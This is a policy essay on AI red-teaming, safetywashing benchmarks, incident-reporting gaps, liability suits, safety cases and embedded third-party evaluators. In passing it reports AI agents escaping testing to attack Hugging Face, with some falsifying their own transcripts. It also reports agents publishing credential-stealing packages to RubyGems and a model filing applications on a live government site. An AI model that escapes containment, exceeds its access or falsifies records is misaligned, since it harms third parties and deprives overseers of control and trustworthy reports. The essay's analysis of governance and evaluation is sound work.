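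The broader definition covers harms that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot discriminating against a job applicant, which a search limited to hostile attacks might miss. But under this definition, a company could run a list of scripted questions and truthfully report "AI red-teaming", while the public imagines hackers trying everything they can to break the system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends bringing the two practices closer together again, partly so that AI red teams also test the parts of a system that aren't AI.

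The order's definition can't have been the original cause of the confusion. It came three months after the White House fact sheet on the July commitments, and OpenAI had worried about "false assurances" from the term as early as March. Borrowing a word with a tough reputation may have contributed to the confusion, but the dates alone don't establish that.

### Supply, demand and the image of safety

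In early April 2023, President Biden called on AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products. Hours later, OpenAI published an account of its safety measures, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Amid ‘hallucinations,’ OpenAI details how it’s striving to improve the accuracy* (2023). The company may well have been preparing the account already, so the timing doesn't prove that Biden's call prompted it.

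Under the heading "Building increasingly safe AI systems", OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) lists testing, feedback from outside experts, training with human feedback, and monitoring. Six weeks later, Altman's written testimony to the Senate listed the same four activities in the same order. OpenAI also wrote in the April post that "Regulation is needed to ensure that such practices are adopted". It was proposing its existing practices as the content of future rules, though it acknowledged that it could learn only so much in a lab.

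Legislators had few alternatives. Russell wanted mathematical guarantees, but nobody could provide them for large language models. The companies also employed many of the people who understood the available methods.

Spelda and Stritecky argue that safety claims about language models became acceptable because of the practices companies built around their tools, not because of what the tools could do.

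Spelda and Stritecky begin by arguing that neither human feedback training nor testing can guarantee safety. They describe human feedback training as "domain adaptation", which fits a general model to a job such as following instructions. It would guarantee safety only if people's preferences led the training to remove every unsafe ability, but people give incomplete and inconsistent feedback. Spelda and Stritecky compare testing a model to testing software, where the number of possible paths through a program can grow exponentially. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2⁴⁰ paths, or about a trillion. Testers can try only a few, so any claim about the rest depends on an assumption about where the errors are.

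If the tools can't support the claims, people must have accepted them for some other reason. Spelda and Stritecky look for it in the work of Didier Bigo, who studies how institutions handle subjects such as migration and terrorism. On this account, organisations gain the authority to make claims about security by visibly carrying out risk-management routines. AI companies acknowledge a danger, train and red-team their models, and announce research to address the remaining danger. The public comes to see this routine as safety, and governments then write it into policy.

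Many honest caveats did little to weaken the assurance, and vocabulary alone doesn't explain why. A caveat that comes with a research plan can be reassuring. In its August 2022 post, OpenAI described its main technique, admitted that it wouldn't be enough, and set out a programme to find something better. Honest researchers would write the same post, so we can't tell from its form whether it was meant to inform people or calm them.

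Spelda and Stritecky make a conceptual argument and present no new data. Drafts of the order or interviews with the people who wrote it would be much better evidence of what persuaded them. Spelda and Stritecky also go too far in concluding that the order accepted alignment and red teaming as "sufficient for AI safety", since it covered dangerous models even if they had safeguards.

### When a more capable model looks better aligned

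*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) identifies another way the word "alignment" can mislead. It uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as progress on safety, and tests whether common safety benchmarks make this possible.

The researchers first gave each model a capability score based on a dozen benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. The score was the weighted combination of results that best captured the differences between models, and it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

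MT-Bench, an alignment test of 80 multi-turn questions, had a 78.7 per cent correlation with capability. With 26 models, that means a model's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about five places, compared with nearly eleven if the rankings were unrelated. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, had a 62.1 per cent correlation with capability. The two tests' correlations with the computing used in training were almost the same, at 79.8 and 61.5 per cent. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 per cent on average, so these alignment tests gave results much like those of ordinary ability tests.

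A company could therefore build a bigger model and report its higher alignment score as progress on safety, without doing any safety work. But the study compared different models and did not isolate the effect of training. InstructGPT had already shown that people could prefer a small model trained with human feedback to one over 100 times larger.

The result is also dated, since it covers only models from 2024 or earlier. The two benchmarks measured which answers people like, so the finding doesn't apply to Altman's 99 per cent, which was a refusal rate. Ren and colleagues showed that safetywashing was possible, but they didn't show that it had misled any legislator.

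### The case that nobody was confused

A defender of the drafters could accept this history and still deny that they made a mistake. Public rules often require the best available practice without treating it as proof of safety. Governments require driving tests, for example, without assuming that drivers who pass will never crash. If red teaming finds faults that other tests miss, it makes sense to require it while the science improves, rather than have no rule until a method can guarantee safety.

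On one view, "ensure" is the language of press offices and statements of purpose, and the duties in a policy text are a better guide to what a government believes. The texts support this view well. The full White House commitments and Singapore's framework both state that the methods have limits, and the executive order commissioned guidelines for red teaming.

The duties in a policy text can also help test whether its drafters mistook a method for a guarantee. Drafters can require red-teaming while fully understanding its limits. But if red-teaming, whatever the result, released a developer from another duty or earned it an exemption or approval, the drafters would have relied on it as if it established safety.

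| Text | What a developer gains just by using the method |
|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | It keeps one promise, with no exemption or approval |
| Executive Order 14110 | Nothing; it still has to report, even if its model has safeguards |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | It meets the testing duty, but still has to mitigate risks and, under the Code, judge them acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | It may comply if its own framework promises nothing more |
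| China's TC260-003 | Nothing without a passing score |
| Altman's proposed liability rule | Possibly a defence in court |

The results mostly favour the drafters. None of the five adopted texts in the table grants approval just because a developer trained or tested its model in a particular way, and Altman's proposal was only a suggestion. SB 53 is the most doubtful case. It lets companies set their own standards, but that doesn't show that California's legislators thought testing was enough.

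The EU's Code gives lighter treatment to models that are as safe as a "safe reference model." This exemption depends on what the developer knows about the older reference model's risks, not on whether the developer used a named method.

Some benefits that depend on a method are harmless. US copyright law has an exemption for good-faith security research, and Geiger and Chopra wanted agencies to clarify whether it protects people who test a chatbot's guardrails. Such protection would help outsiders find faults without implying that the chatbot is safe.

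The press-office explanation doesn't account for all of the overstatement, because loose wording also appeared on the cover page of the White House commitments and in the order itself, not just in fact sheets.

The test also can't detect reliance that isn't written into a rule, such as when a regulator asks fewer questions after reading about a red team, or a legislator decides that a bill can wait. No exemption or approval depended on Blumenthal's private meeting with Altman, for example, but he still remembered the meeting as an assurance.

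## What the confusion costs policy

Critics blame misplaced trust in training and testing for several kinds of harm. In the best-documented case, a company released a faulty model after it passed tests that didn't check for the fault. Most of the other harms are real or at least likely, but nobody has traced them to a policy text that treated a method as a guarantee.

In the table, "shown" means a documented case links the harm to trust in a method, "plausible" means there is evidence for part of the mechanism, and "conjectured" means there is only an argument.

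| Alleged cost | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Someone releases a model because it passed a test that could not have caught the problem | Shown for companies |
| A rule fixes a method that later dates | Plausible; definitions have already dated |
| Developers work on the test score instead of safety | Plausible |
| Lawmakers neglect the investigation of incidents | The neglect is shown, its cause conjectured |
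| A developer escapes liability because it did the testing | Plausible |
| Officials misjudge models that anyone can retrain | Plausible |
| Paperwork burdens developers and makes nobody safer | Plausible |

### Tests that could not have caught the problem

A test is useful for a release decision only if models with a given fault are more likely to fail than models without it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that a model encourages delusions. If the test catches this fault nine times in ten and never fails a sound model, a pass lowers the chance to about 1 in 40. If the test has no questions about delusions, a pass leaves the chance at 1 in 5, though it probably makes the regulator more confident in the model.

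The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest case, because OpenAI admitted that none of the tests behind the launch decision measured sycophancy. But no policy text had told OpenAI to trust those tests. None of the American or European rules discussed so far requires an official to approve a model before release, so this problem is still only a risk for those governments. The risk would grow if they started approving models.

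### Rules that go out of date

Anthropic's safety training data for Claude 4 consisted mostly of chats, which had been good enough until the models began to use tools. Anthropic could change its training, but if a statute had required training mostly on chats, the legislature would have had to amend the statute first.

The documented examples of outdated law concern definitions and thresholds, not methods. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's drafters defined a "serious incident" for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not change the definition when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

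When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, only "property" could plausibly have applied, and that word seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines do count serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office anyway. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

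Thresholds based on computing power have a similar problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, argued that its threshold might eventually catch routine models and miss smaller, more efficient ones with worrying abilities. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years they could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing power, and the rule would not cover the new model.

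SB 53, which California adopted, requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Institute for Law & AI notes that public data don't confirm whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models rather than the models. SB 53 already does this in part, since its main duties depend on a company's revenue.

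Drafters have been more careful about methods. Article 55 of the AI Act, for example, requires state-of-the-art evaluation, a standard that can change without an amendment. Semafor complains that AI laws become outdated "almost immediately" and cites a new California law that lets independent organisations test frontier models before release. That seems a poor example, because a law can specify who does the testing without specifying how.

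### Working on the score

If a rule names a test, as Executive Order 14110 did with red teaming, developers have a reason to spend money on raising their score. Kutasov and colleagues showed that a better score needn't mean better behaviour elsewhere. There is no documented case of a company spending money this way because of a policy text. China's pass marks would be the natural place to look for one.

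A company can also make its results look better by testing less. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries have to cover only the assessments the developers chose to do. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing these risks less thoroughly.

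This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. An essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who argued in 2006 that corporate routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants. An engineer who notices something strange outside the required tests may have nowhere on the form to report it.

### After something goes wrong

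*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) argues that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developers must keep.

The Hugging Face attack shows why the gap matters. California later alleged in a complaint against OpenAI that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. Yet the state laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, a conclusion that Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* attributes to a legal analysis published in Lawfare that July.

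In California, the difficulty starts with the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer has to report:

- Theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury.
- Loss of control over a model also counts only if it causes death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
- A model's deception of its developer counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer has to judge.

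Even when an incident qualifies, the developer must report only the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. The Institute for Law & AI finds nothing in SB 53 that lets Cal OES demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

An investigator would need much more, starting with the exact versions of the models, their instructions and the records of what they did. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts, so the investigator would also need independent logs to check the transcripts against. The institute wants developers to preserve evidence for five years. It also wants Cal OES to have the power to compel records and testimony, and to examine the systems with outside experts.

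People already disagree about the cause of such incidents. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames recent testing failures on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, not on models outsmarting their developers. If that's right, developers mainly need better-isolated computers, but those may not be enough if models are finding ways out of well-built environments. A red-team report written before the incident can't show which explanation is right, but a good investigation might.

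It's much less clear that faith in testing caused the gap. The day after President Biden signed his executive order in 2023, Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety* quoted Brian J. Chen of the research institute Data & Society, who said that red teaming as a policy solution had sidelined other forms of accountability. Chen meant impact assessments and public participation rather than incident investigation. Chen's colleague Ranjit Singh thought red teaming was favored because it was well established and easy for companies to focus on. These were informed opinions, but neither Chen nor Singh pointed to a provision that lawmakers had dropped because they trusted red teams.

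A simpler explanation is that SB 53's drafters were probably thinking of more familiar disasters, since California adopted the law in 2025, before hundreds of agents had broken out of a test. They also required incident reports, so they can't have believed testing would prevent every failure.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how governments have started to respond. The White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. California's governor has also ordered officials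 to recommend a new definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control.

### Testing as a defence in court

In 2023, Altman proposed that liability should depend partly on whether a developer had built reasonable safeguards. OpenAI has since cited its testing in court.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that GPT-4o discouraged him from seeking help and helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied in November that the model had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company also argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the claims were barred by Section 230, a US law that largely shields online platforms from liability for content.

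The testing claim, as summarised in the news report, gives a subject (mental health) but no failure rate or pass mark. The length of the test conversations also matters because, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, long conversations can weaken safety training. A model could do well in short exchanges and still fail someone who talks to it every day.

OpenAI put more weight on causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's statement that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. That figure covers only the good replies. A hundred referrals don't cancel out one reply that encourages suicide, so a court would also want to know about the bad ones.

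The value of testing as a legal defense depends on the claim. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* includes claims of both negligence and strict product liability. Evidence of careful testing can directly help a company defend against a negligence claim, because it helps show that the company took reasonable care. Strict liability depends mainly on whether the product was defective, so a careful company can still lose.

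Other legal defences don't depend on testing. A lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped it.

Plaintiffs also cite OpenAI's testing in their claims against it. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026) alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a single week. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the primary charge as making unfounded claims of safety. The states also allege that OpenAI hurried from one release to the next with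 insufficient testing, and Iowa's suit has a separate count on the company's testing of autonomous agents.

California's lawsuit of 16 November most directly challenges an assurance about testing. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. OpenAI allegedly broke its own policies and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, missed signs that agents had already escaped. These allegations are unproven. OpenAI says it is working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

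A developer has offered testing as evidence of care, but none of these reports describes a court accepting that evidence. For now, an imprecise assurance seems at least as likely to get a company sued as to protect it.

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a proposed version of California's SB 813 that would shield developers from liability claims if they complied with third-party standards. A standard that required only red teaming would give the method the legal force that the adopted texts have so far not given it. The shield would be much easier to defend if the standard required a demonstrated level of safety. California's legislature passed a version of the bill in August 2026.

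### Models that anyone can retrain

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. Even harmless fine-tuning can remove refusals, so a regulator can't rely on a good red-team result for the published version to predict how retrained copies will behave. OpenAI started withdrawing its bad GPT-4o update within three days, but a developer that has published weights, as Meta has with Llama, can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

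An official who trusted the original test could therefore badly underestimate an open-weight model. There is good evidence for the technical weakness, but no documented case of an official making this mistake. Some policy texts, including Executive Order 14110 and the EU's Code of Practice, clearly anticipated the mistake.

Officials could also make the opposite mistake of restricting every open-weight model only because refusals are easy to remove. Removing a weak model's refusals doesn't make it an expert on viruses. The Knight essay reports critics' argument that rules focused on models can hinder useful applications while doing little to prevent harm, and it calls many such criticisms compelling.

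### Paperwork

Some people who want stricter rules and some who want lighter ones complain that companies may produce documents without making anything safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which favors stricter rules, argues that a large company could write, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" in its framework and still satisfy SB 53, even though the framework would protect nobody.

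Illinois's SB 315 is also mainly a disclosure law, though it adds audits. The law firm Akerman compares it to American securities regulation, under which companies must disclose information and investors evaluate it. This approach works only if someone can interpret the disclosures. An investor can compare two companies' profits, but a member of the public can learn little from comparing their descriptions of red teaming.

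Although the American Enterprise Institute is a think tank that generally favours free markets, its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. It also credits disclosure with holding developers to their safety commitments. The pace of change is a good argument against fixing a test in law, but it doesn't answer the objection that a company can choose commitments that are easy to keep.

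Nobody in this debate gives a good figure for the total burden. One partial figure is the equivalent of $400,000 in AI tokens (the units in which companies charge for using a model) that the evaluator METR needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI paid for. That is 0.08 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the level at which the main state duties begin. Eighty investigations at that price would cost $32 million, or 6.4 per cent of revenue, although most incidents would presumably be smaller. A start-up could not afford this, but the revenue threshold exempts it from the main duties.

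Some evidence suggests that the required documents miss important things. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to the attorney general's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it disclosed only 27 such incidents publicly. A state that relied on published frameworks and narrow incident reports might never have learned the higher number.

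### Cars, drugs and aircraft

A safety test doesn't need to be perfect. Regulators approve cars, drugs and aircraft on the basis of imperfect tests, and most people think this is sensible. It would be unfair to dismiss AI testing just because it can't guarantee safety, but the tests for cars, drugs and aircraft come with support that AI testing mostly lacks.

| What supports the test | Drugs, cars and aircraft | Large language models |
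|---|---|---|
| Known conditions of use | A drug has a stated dose and illness; an airliner has limits on weight and speed | Users can ask almost anything, and customers can add tools or retrain the model |
| Agreed measures of failure | Deaths, injuries and mechanical failures are fairly easy to recognise | People dispute what counts as harmful for many kinds of output |
| Data from the field | Doctors report side effects, and investigators examine crashes | Reporting duties are new and narrow |

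*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) makes two arguments against treating AI like other products. One is that a finished model's behaviour in development and testing doesn't reliably indicate how it will behave once people use it. This is still a serious problem, particularly for models that recognise tests. But the claim is too broad, since OpenAI's simulations based on real coding tasks provide some evidence of how models behave in similar work inside the company.

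Korzekwa also argues that AI can do substantial harm before release. A car with faulty brakes doesn't endanger the public until it is on the road, but a model may be able to reach the internet while it is still being tested. This argument looked speculative in 2023, but the Hugging Face attack has since confirmed it. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a regulator who inspected only finished products would not have examined it.

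Korzekwa, who admits to being no expert on product regulation, thinks similar rules might be useful alongside others. Drug approval supports that more moderate position. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, its rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three, and the same limit applies to chatbot tests. Regulators can approve the drug anyway and watch for reports from doctors. The trial is useful because its patients resemble the people who will take the drug and because someone keeps counting side effects after approval.

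Cars are also a useful comparison for the misuse argument in the Raine case. The Knight essay points out that carmakers must plan for failures caused by "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle, even if the contract forbids it. People in distress tell chatbots things that the terms of use prohibit, just as drivers speed. Under the same approach, a developer would have to test for such conversations rather than rely on the ban.

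The comparison works best for narrow products. A chatbot that only helps a bank's customers find their branch has known conditions of use and an obvious measure of failure, and the bank can check a random sample of its conversations every month. Nobody can yet specify the conditions of use nearly as well for a general-purpose agent with internet access.

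## How a policy text can ask for evidence of safety

A policy text can require a developer to make a specific claim about its model, support it with evidence and let someone else check it, instead of naming a method. Safety cases, declared assumptions, outside assessors and mathematical proofs can all help. Only proofs are guarantees in the strict sense, and so far they cover ordinary software rather than what a language model says.

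A hypothetical company plans to sell a coding assistant, a model that writes and runs programs. One risk is that someone with no hacking skill will use it to break into a hospital's computers.

### Writing a safety case

A safety case for that one risk might look like this:

| Part | Coding assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4 does not give unskilled members of the public a practical way to break into hospital computers |
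| Argument | The model could write the attack code, but it refuses nearly all such requests, and a monitor closes the account of anyone who persists |
| Evidence | Three outside teams each needed at least 40 hours to get round the refusals; the monitor flagged their accounts after about two hours |
| Assumptions | Attackers are no more skilled than the testers; nobody publishes a working jailbreak; banned users cannot easily return; nobody steals the model's weights |

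The case is set out this way so that it is easy to challenge. For example, if a banned user can open a new account in five minutes, they could use twenty accounts for two hours each and match the testers' 40 hours. The company would then have to make it harder for banned users to return, or find better evidence.

Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for AI into four groups. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause the harm, that controls would prevent it, that the model can be trusted not to try, or (for future systems) that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. The coding assistant's case relies on controls. Goemans and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for the inability argument and applied it to hacking.

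Developers have since begun to write such arguments about their own models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. This would cover models still in training, which a rule about release would miss. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

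The main objection to safety cases is that a developer writes its own and wants it to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, so they treated the work as paperwork and missed serious dangers.

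Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the argument and found that it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

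METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It eventually agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and there were no public reports of the model automating any key field. So the conclusion was probably right, but the case for it was poor. An official who checked only that Anthropic had filed a report would not have learned either of these things.

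### Making the developer say what it assumes

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulation based on evaluations should oblige developers to list the assumptions behind them and justify each one. Three of the assumptions they discuss apply directly to the coding assistant:

- The developer has thought of the important ways the model could cause harm. It may have considered strangers attacking a hospital but not a dismissed employee who still has a password.
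- The test tasks are good substitutes for the real ones. Breaking into a practice server may be much easier or harder than breaking into a hospital's.
- The testers brought out the model's full ability. A model that fails with a crude set of tools may succeed with better ones.

Small doubts about each assumption add up. Suppose the conclusion of a safety case depends on five assumptions, each 90 per cent likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If they aren't, the chance could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. A developer could therefore be quite confident in each assumption and still have little reason to be confident in the conclusion.

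Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop if the evaluations show unacceptable danger or if the developer can't adequately justify the assumptions. They also think many of the assumptions can't be well justified at present, so their rule, taken literally, would halt much frontier development now. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has called for such a halt, and they would probably be less concerned about this result than a legislature would.

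A less strict rule could require a declaration of assumptions and let the regulator demand better evidence for the weakest one. The declarations may then be boilerplate, such as "We assume that our tests are representative", which no one can act on. To avoid this, drafters could ask for an observation that would prove each assumption wrong, such as "more than 1 in 20 banned users open a new account within a week".

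People also cannot declare an assumption they haven't noticed. Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, few OpenAI employees would have thought to list "users do not reward flattery" as an assumption.

### Letting outsiders in

A safety case needs a critic with access to the facts. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six have company equipment, desks and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. That makes the arrangement sound a little stronger than it is, since bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

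A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for several of them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own terms in unusual detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
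|---|---|---|---|
| Team or time | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected tests; more only if OpenAI agrees |
| What it may publish | Its risk assessments; Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
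| What the company may redact | Material in preset categories; Anthropic decides what falls in them | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

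METR's assignment is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it seems closer to consultancy than inspection.

Apollo's brief is a good example for drafters. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' controls, that strong tests and red teaming don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it when used inside the company, and that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. Red teaming is evidence for one of the four claims, and Apollo can report that this claim failed.

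Apollo may be unable to reach a firm finding because, by its account, OpenAI narrowed the pilot, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December. Researchers had complained earlier, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. But the public at least knows about these limits, because the assessors negotiated the right to describe them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

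### What the redactions removed

The Anthropic arrangement has already produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. After an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier that year, METR could state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, with marked exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

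A parliamentary committee in London asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers work faster. White refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. White also confirmed METR's finding that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

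Anthropic's reason for withholding details has some merit, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could make the problem worse. But members of Parliament still have the conclusion without most of its basis, and must trust METR much as they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

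A policy text could settle the dispute over secrecy by requiring that the complete report go to a public body with a duty of confidentiality. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than filing them away unread, but the committee is not a regulator.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Security researchers commonly allow this for software flaws. A law should set a maximum delay, or people could be using a faulty model for months before they learn of the fault.

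### A very young profession

Company auditors have shared standards, examinations and a long record of lawsuits over their mistakes, while AI evaluators have little of this. When Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as another assessor in September 2026, its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so its incentives differ from a nonprofit's. Transluce avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but few organisations could work for free every time a company releases a model.

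Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, raised other difficulties in October, as EconoTimes reports. Evaluators' results are hard to compare because their methods are inconsistent, and repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. Testing a model alone can also mislead, because a weaker model with better surrounding software may outperform a stronger one. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits while lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do. Illinois has already passed a law requiring them from 2028.

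The Carnegie Endowment's November report on "trust but verify" depends on this profession maturing quickly. Singer and colleagues say that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. To address this, they favor the approach of SB 53. They say California still needs a stronger evaluation system and enough information about serious incidents, and should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

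This is sensible, but verifying is expensive, and few people can do it. By the time the report came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to California's emergency services office and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. A fourth contributor works at Transluce. The report discloses these affiliations, and nothing suggests that they distorted its advice. But a state that wants independent checkers will have to compete for them with the companies they would check.

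### Where a proof is possible

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes using a mathematical specification, a world model and a verifier. These would make much of this argument about trust unnecessary, because an official wouldn't have to judge whether the red team was clever enough.

Critics mostly doubt that anyone can describe the world in enough detail. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of biology or human society precise enough for those proofs to apply to real people. The proposal allows for approximate world models and for AI helping to build them. That may be enough for a machine in a factory, but a chatbot's world model would have to include everyone who might read its answers.

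Another long-standing objection was that formal verification took too much labor, but this has changed. According to Anthropic's October 2026 announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years. Anthropic worked with a partner called Theorem and used Claude to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after Claude had patched bugs it found.

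Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* why proofs can be trusted even when a language model writes them. A small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense along the way.

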